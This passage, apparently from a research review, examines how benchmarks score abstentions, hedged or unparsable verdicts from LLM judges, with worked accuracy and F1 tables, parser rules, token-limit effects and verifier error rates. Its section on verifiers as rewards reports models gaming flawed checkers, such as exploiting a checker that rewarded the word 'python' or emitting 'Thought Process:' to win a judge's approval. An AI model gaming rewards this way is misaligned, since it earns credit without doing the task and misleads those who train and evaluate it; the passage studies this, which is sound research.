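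This makes it less likely that a model avoids saying yes because it has weighed the penalty for being wrong. It could still have learned in training to be cautious by a fixed amount, and the models that Laubrock tested did shift their criterion when the prompt stated a base rate. The experiment offered a choice between answering and abstaining, and nobody seems to have varied the penalties for a wrong yes and a wrong no separately.

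The same experiment also suggests a practical remedy. When Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence, instead of leaving the decision to the model, DeepSeek's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.610 to −0.033. Its stated confidence contained useful information that it had not used in its own decisions.

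## How the treatment of hedged answers changes a benchmark score

When a model gives no verdict, the people who run the benchmark still have to score the reply, and their choice can move accuracy by almost 20 points. Suppose a model judges 1,000 statements, half of them true:

| | Yes | No | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 true statements | 300 | 50 | 150 |
| 500 false statements | 20 | 430 | 50 |

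The model gave 800 verdicts, and 730 of them were right. The other 200 replies are abstentions or non-committal answers, and three quarters of them concern true statements. Four common rules give four different accuracies:

| Treatment of the 200 missing verdicts | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | (300 + 430) / 1,000 | 73.0% |
| Count them as "no" | (300 + 430 + 50) / 1,000 | 78.0% |
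| Replace them with coin flips | (300 + 430 + ½ × 200) / 1,000 | 83.0% (expected) |
| Drop them | (300 + 430) / 800 | about 91.3% |

### What each rule measures

When missing verdicts count as wrong, accuracy is the share of all questions on which the user got a right verdict. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, scores refusals, unreadable answers and technical failures this way so that no model can raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions. The drawback is that "I don't know" gets the same score as a false statement, and Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of scoring for guessing.

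Counting hedged answers as "no" suits a filter that lets through only what the judge has confirmed. *HIVE* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations, labels an answer as hallucinated whenever its program cannot read the judge's reply. Under this rule, the model in the example accepts 60% of the true statements and rejects 96% of the false ones, the same rates as the imaginary judge in the first section. That judge's conservative bias (c = 0.75) could therefore come from a model that answers with an outright "no" to only 10% of true statements and gives no verdict on another 30%.

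Dropping the missing verdicts shows how far a user can trust the verdicts the model does give. The resulting score should be reported with coverage, the share of items with a verdict (here 80%). As *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, a high score on the readable answers does not establish that a model reliably gives readable answers. Dropping items also changes the test, because the remaining set has 350 true statements and 450 false ones. The base rate falls from 50% to about 44%, and c falls from 0.75 to about 0.3.

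Scoring hedged answers as coin flips allows a fair comparison with a judge that always gives a definite answer. This assumes the model would do no better than chance on the 200 items, so a model that guesses better than that would score above 83.0% if it had to choose.

The choice of rule can also change which of two models scores higher. A second judge that always gives a verdict and is right 80% of the time would score higher than this one under the first two rules and lower under the other two.

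F1, a score that combines precision and recall for one class, adds another choice. If missing verdicts count as "no", then for the class "true" there are 300 hits, 20 false alarms and 200 misses, and for the class "false" there are 480 hits, 200 false alarms and 20 misses:

F1 for "true" = 2 × 300 / (2 × 300 + 20 + 200) ≈ 0.73

F1 for "false" = 2 × 480 / (2 × 480 + 200 + 20) ≈ 0.81

Hallucination detectors usually treat the false answers as the class to find, which gives the higher number for a cautious judge.

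Some benchmarks use two rules at once. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), which tests whether models detect mismatches between mathematical statements and their formal versions, leaves failed verdicts out of F1 but keeps them in the denominator of accuracy. In the example, this would give an accuracy of 73.0% and an F1 of 0.90 for "true", with the gap due entirely to the 200 missing verdicts.

### How a program reads a verdict

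Most benchmarks use a program to find the verdict in the reply, and these programs differ in how they handle hedged wording such as "partly correct". *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses this in its prompt by instructing the judge to reply "true" only if the statement is fully correct and "false" if it contains any error. Replies without either word count as parse failures, and for one set of results the researchers repeated the request until no failures remained. This makes the table complete, but it may also turn an honest abstention into a verdict.

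The script *eval pope*, which scores yes-or-no answers about images, keeps only the first sentence of a reply. It records a "no" if that sentence contains the word "no" or "not", and a "yes" otherwise. "Partly correct", "This cannot be confirmed" and "I don't know" therefore all count as "yes", while "I do not know" counts as "no". If all 200 missing verdicts in the example became "yes", accuracy would be 88.0% and the model would hardly look cautious.

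*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) initially had the opposite fault. It asked twelve models whether code was ready for use, comments were appropriate and meals were healthy, to test whether a run of earlier "no" answers would affect the next one. The first parsing program had more and broader patterns for "no" than for "yes", such as any use of the word "avoid". When the opening word of a reply did not settle the answer, the program checked for "no" first, so it counted mixed and hedged replies as "no". A revised program treated both answers alike. Among roughly 76,000 replies, it moved 1,643 from "no" to "yes", 325 from unreadable to "yes", and 366 from "no" to unreadable. The first parser had therefore caused part of the models' apparent preference for "no". The effect under study became larger after the correction, because the first parser had inflated the "no" answers in the comparison condition.

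Even the revised program could not read 7.1% of the replies in the final data, and the share varied widely between models. It was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B and 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, which both tended to write conditional answers such as "This depends on...", but only 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Temkit dropped these replies and found a main effect of −0.17 standard deviations. It calculated that the effect could have been anywhere from −0.03 to −0.32, depending on what the dropped replies would have been, though both extremes are unlikely.

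In the worked example, the lower bound on accuracy is 73.0%, if every missing verdict would have been wrong, and the upper bound is 93.0%, if every one would have been right. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) gives the same kind of bounds for 185 unfinished replies out of 8,640. Only 2% of the replies are missing, so the bounds are close together and the scoring rule has little effect on the score.

Missing verdicts can also look like some other bias. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) found that Claude Sonnet chose the first of two responses in only 4.5% of cases, which looks like a strong preference for the second. They attribute the low rate to parsing, since 43% of the model's replies were malformed. They record refusals separately from malformed replies because declining to answer is a different problem from answering in the wrong format. One judge declined a quarter of the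 items in one task.

Long replies are hard to score because they may contain several verdicts. A program that takes the first one may pick up an early guess. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* searches from the end for an answer in the requested format and, if it finds none, uses the last label word in the text. But that word can also give the wrong verdict, as in "so I would not call this correct".

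A second model, rather than a fixed program, can read the reply. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, does not allow its grading model to piece together an answer from passing mentions. One tested model named the right type of security flaw while reasoning, but then contradicted itself and never settled on an answer, so the grader recorded "NONE".

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) sorts its parsing failures into contradictory answers (47%), answers buried in thousands of tokens (31%), and output such as endless repetition (22%). The paper calls these genuine model faults and gives this as a reason to exclude them from accuracy scores. This is a better reason to count them as wrong, because excluding them raises the model's score.

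### Reaching the token limit

*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains another way that reasoning models can fail to give a verdict. Testers set a token limit, often copied from a test of ordinary models. If the reasoning exceeds that limit, the reply stops before the answer and the item scores zero, although the model might have answered correctly with a higher limit.

This can affect most of a test. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), 65% of replies on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 57% on the medical test MedQA reached the limit. In *Same question, different history* (2026), the reasoning model GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer only about 23% of the time. Switching off its reasoning raised the figure to about 95%, but the results then describe the model without its reasoning, so this fix would not work for a study of how reasoning affects verdicts.

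Scoring needs to check that the model finished reasoning as well as that the program found a verdict, because a verdict from an unfinished trace may be one the model was about to reject. In *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a judge model's reasoning reached the limit in 63.3% of 2,000 replies, and the program still found a label in them.

Lost answers distort a comparison most when one condition loses more of them than the other. In a pilot experiment in the same paper, 50% to 53% of answers stopped early when the prompt contained extra context, compared with 38.6% without it, and the researchers discarded the pilot. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) makes the same point about testing a model with and without reasoning. If one condition produces fewer readable answers, the difference in accuracy may come from the scoring.

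Token limits could make a model look more conservative than it is. Confirming a statement can take more checking than rejecting it, as with the Prolog proofs, so models may reason longer about true statements and hit the limit more often. A benchmark that counts missing verdicts as "no" would then count these unfinished replies as rejections of true statements. This is a conjecture, but a tester can check it by counting unfinished replies separately for true and false statements.

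A larger token limit reduces the number of replies that end without an answer but does not eliminate them. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tests models on legal documents, 17 replies from Qwen models still had no answer after 32,768 tokens. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found several causes in *Process Reward Models That Think*, where they used reasoning models to check mathematical solutions. Some replies started solving the problem from scratch and never judged the given solution. Others repeated themselves or kept trying new approaches until they ran out of tokens. For one 14-billion-parameter model, accurate checks usually took under 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones took 7,000 to 8,000. Training on 1,000 well-formed examples sharply reduced the share of replies without a usable verdict in every model except QwQ-32B-Preview, where the share rose slightly.

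### Consistent because it never commits

Scores for consistency have a similar weakness. In the logic test by Mohammad and Hasan, let p be the probability that a model says the conclusion follows, and q the probability that it says the negation follows. Two of the paper's measures are

commitment = p + q

violation = max(0, p + q − 1)

A conclusion and its negation cannot both follow from consistent premises, so a sum above 1 is a contradiction. But any sum of 1 or less gives a violation of zero, however the model arrived at it. Suppose the conclusion does follow:

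| Model | p | q | Commitment | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Non-committal | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |

All three models are perfectly consistent. Measuring commitment identifies the non-committal model, and measuring accuracy on the problems where a model commits distinguishes the model that is right from the one that is wrong.

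The commitment measure also has a flaw, because a model with p = q = 0.5 has a commitment of 1 even though it favors neither verdict. Coverage excludes this case because neither probability is high enough to count as a verdict.

Qwen2.5-3B, the most consistent of the four models, had an average commitment of 0.115 and an average violation of 0.025. It committed on 15 of the 204 problems and was right on 12 of them. TinyLlama-1.1B had an average commitment of 1.698 and was right on only 34.6% of the problems it covered. Overall accuracy hardly distinguishes the two, at 38.2% and 34.3%. (The 38.2% must be slightly too high. Twelve right verdicts plus all 62 problems where "uncertain" was correct would make only 36.3%.)

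The prompt allowed only YES or NO and defined NO as "does not follow", so Qwen abstained by answering NO to both questions. That is correct when the premises don't settle the matter. But Qwen abstained on all but 6.3% of the problems where the conclusion did follow, and on all but 3.2% of those where the premises left the matter open, so whether it abstained had little to do with whether the conclusion followed.

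The measures are more informative for statements of fact. Either the statement or its negation is true, so p + q should be 1, and a sum well below 1 shows a bias against saying yes. This calculation is nearly the same as the one for β in the section on answer options, but applied to one item at a time.

### When the verdict becomes a reward

Many developers train models on rewards from an automatic checker, or verifier, which gives 1 point to an answer it accepts and 0 to any other, so a missing verdict affects what the model learns.

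Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors. If the verifier wrongly rejects a share ρ⁻ of the correct answers and wrongly accepts a share ρ⁺ of the incorrect ones, a correct answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and an incorrect one earns ρ⁺. The difference is the signal from which the model learns:

J = 1 − ρ⁻ − ρ⁺

If the judge in the worked example supplied the rewards, J would be 1 − 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.56 with missing verdicts counted as "no", and 1 − 0.10 − 0.14 = 0.76 with them counted as "yes".

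By the formula, rewarding unreadable verdicts would give the stronger signal, but the formula assumes random errors, and a model in training can learn to cause errors that earn it reward. In one experiment in the review, a checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. With a language model as judge, 94.26% of another model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which that judge tended to approve. If unreadable verdicts earned a point, a model could presumably learn to write answers that leave the judge undecided. Counting them as "no" leaves some correct answers unrewarded but avoids that risk.

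The review's error rates do not support the idea that judges in general avoid saying yes:

| Verifier | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% |

Fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, often because the format is unexpected, while model-based verifiers more often err by accepting incorrect ones. AceMath-7B-RM is the exception in the review, but the incorrect answers it was tested on were artificially corrupted and may have been easy to spot.

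False rejections usually harm training less than false acceptances do. In a programming experiment with J fixed at 0.3, the final score was 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. False rejections still do harm, and they may occur where correct answers are scarcest. One verifier without access to reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

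Verifiers that models write themselves, by contrast, err strongly toward rejection. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote programs to check solutions to 222 tasks, such as handling a bank customer's request or repairing software. The programs accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of the valid solutions, depending on the model, and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the invalid ones.

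When a program crashes or times out, it gives no verdict, and Yin and colleagues keep the case in the denominator without credit. They report that each model's programs returned an explicit "fail" for at least 57.1% of the valid solutions they did not accept, and for some models, all of them. The gap therefore comes mainly from real rejections, although a program that catches its own internal error and returns "fail" is also counted as giving a verdict.

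In the records of nine models, programs that rejected every solution produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of these false rejections. One program for a credit-card task rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless look-up. The model that wrote it had never confirmed that any complete solution could pass. This resembles the requirement expansion that Peng and colleagues saw in judge models, except that here the extra requirement is in the code and applies to every solution. More reasoning changed little. Raising GPT-6 Astra's effort from low to high increased acceptance of valid solutions by 2.8 points in one setup and changed it by less than a point in another.

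The two sources are compatible, because Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. In their review, tests written by language models also erred mostly by rejecting correct answers. A model that reads an answer may accept a wrong one because the explanation is fluent. A program checks the answer against fixed conditions, so it can reject a correct answer for failing a single unnecessary condition.

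### What to report

The table of six counts at the start of this section is the most useful thing a paper can print, because every score in the example can be calculated from it. A paper without room for the table should give the base rate, the yes-rate, both error rates, and the share of items without a verdict, separately for true and false statements. In the worked example, the base rate is 50% and the yes-rate is 32.0%. The model rejected 10% of the true statements and gave no verdict on 30%. It accepted 4% of the false ones and gave no verdict on 10%. Readers need the base rate to account for reversals like the one between the two GLM judges.

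The paper should also state the extraction rule, including how the program handles "partly correct", two conflicting verdicts and replies that reach the token limit. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, treats missing, ambiguous and conflicting verdicts as invalid. It reports separately how often a judge gave a usable verdict and how often it followed the requested format exactly, so a reader can distinguish a missing or unclear verdict from a formatting error.

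Finally, if the verdict depends on a threshold, researchers should choose it on separate data. Mohammad and Hasan show how much the choice can change a model's score. With their loosest threshold, the model Phi-2 committed on 58.3% of the problems and was right on 48.7% of those. With the strictest, it committed on 13.7% and was right on 75.0%. Qwen2.5-3B reached 100%, but on only about three problems. A threshold set to meet a limit on false alarms, such as the 1% that Chegini and colleagues used, should also be chosen on separate data, because a threshold fitted to the test items will usually look better than it would on new ones. If researchers set the threshold after seeing some of the results, they can at least say so, as Bellibatlu and colleagues do about their cut-off for a meaningful effect, which they set after seeing the results for their first judge.
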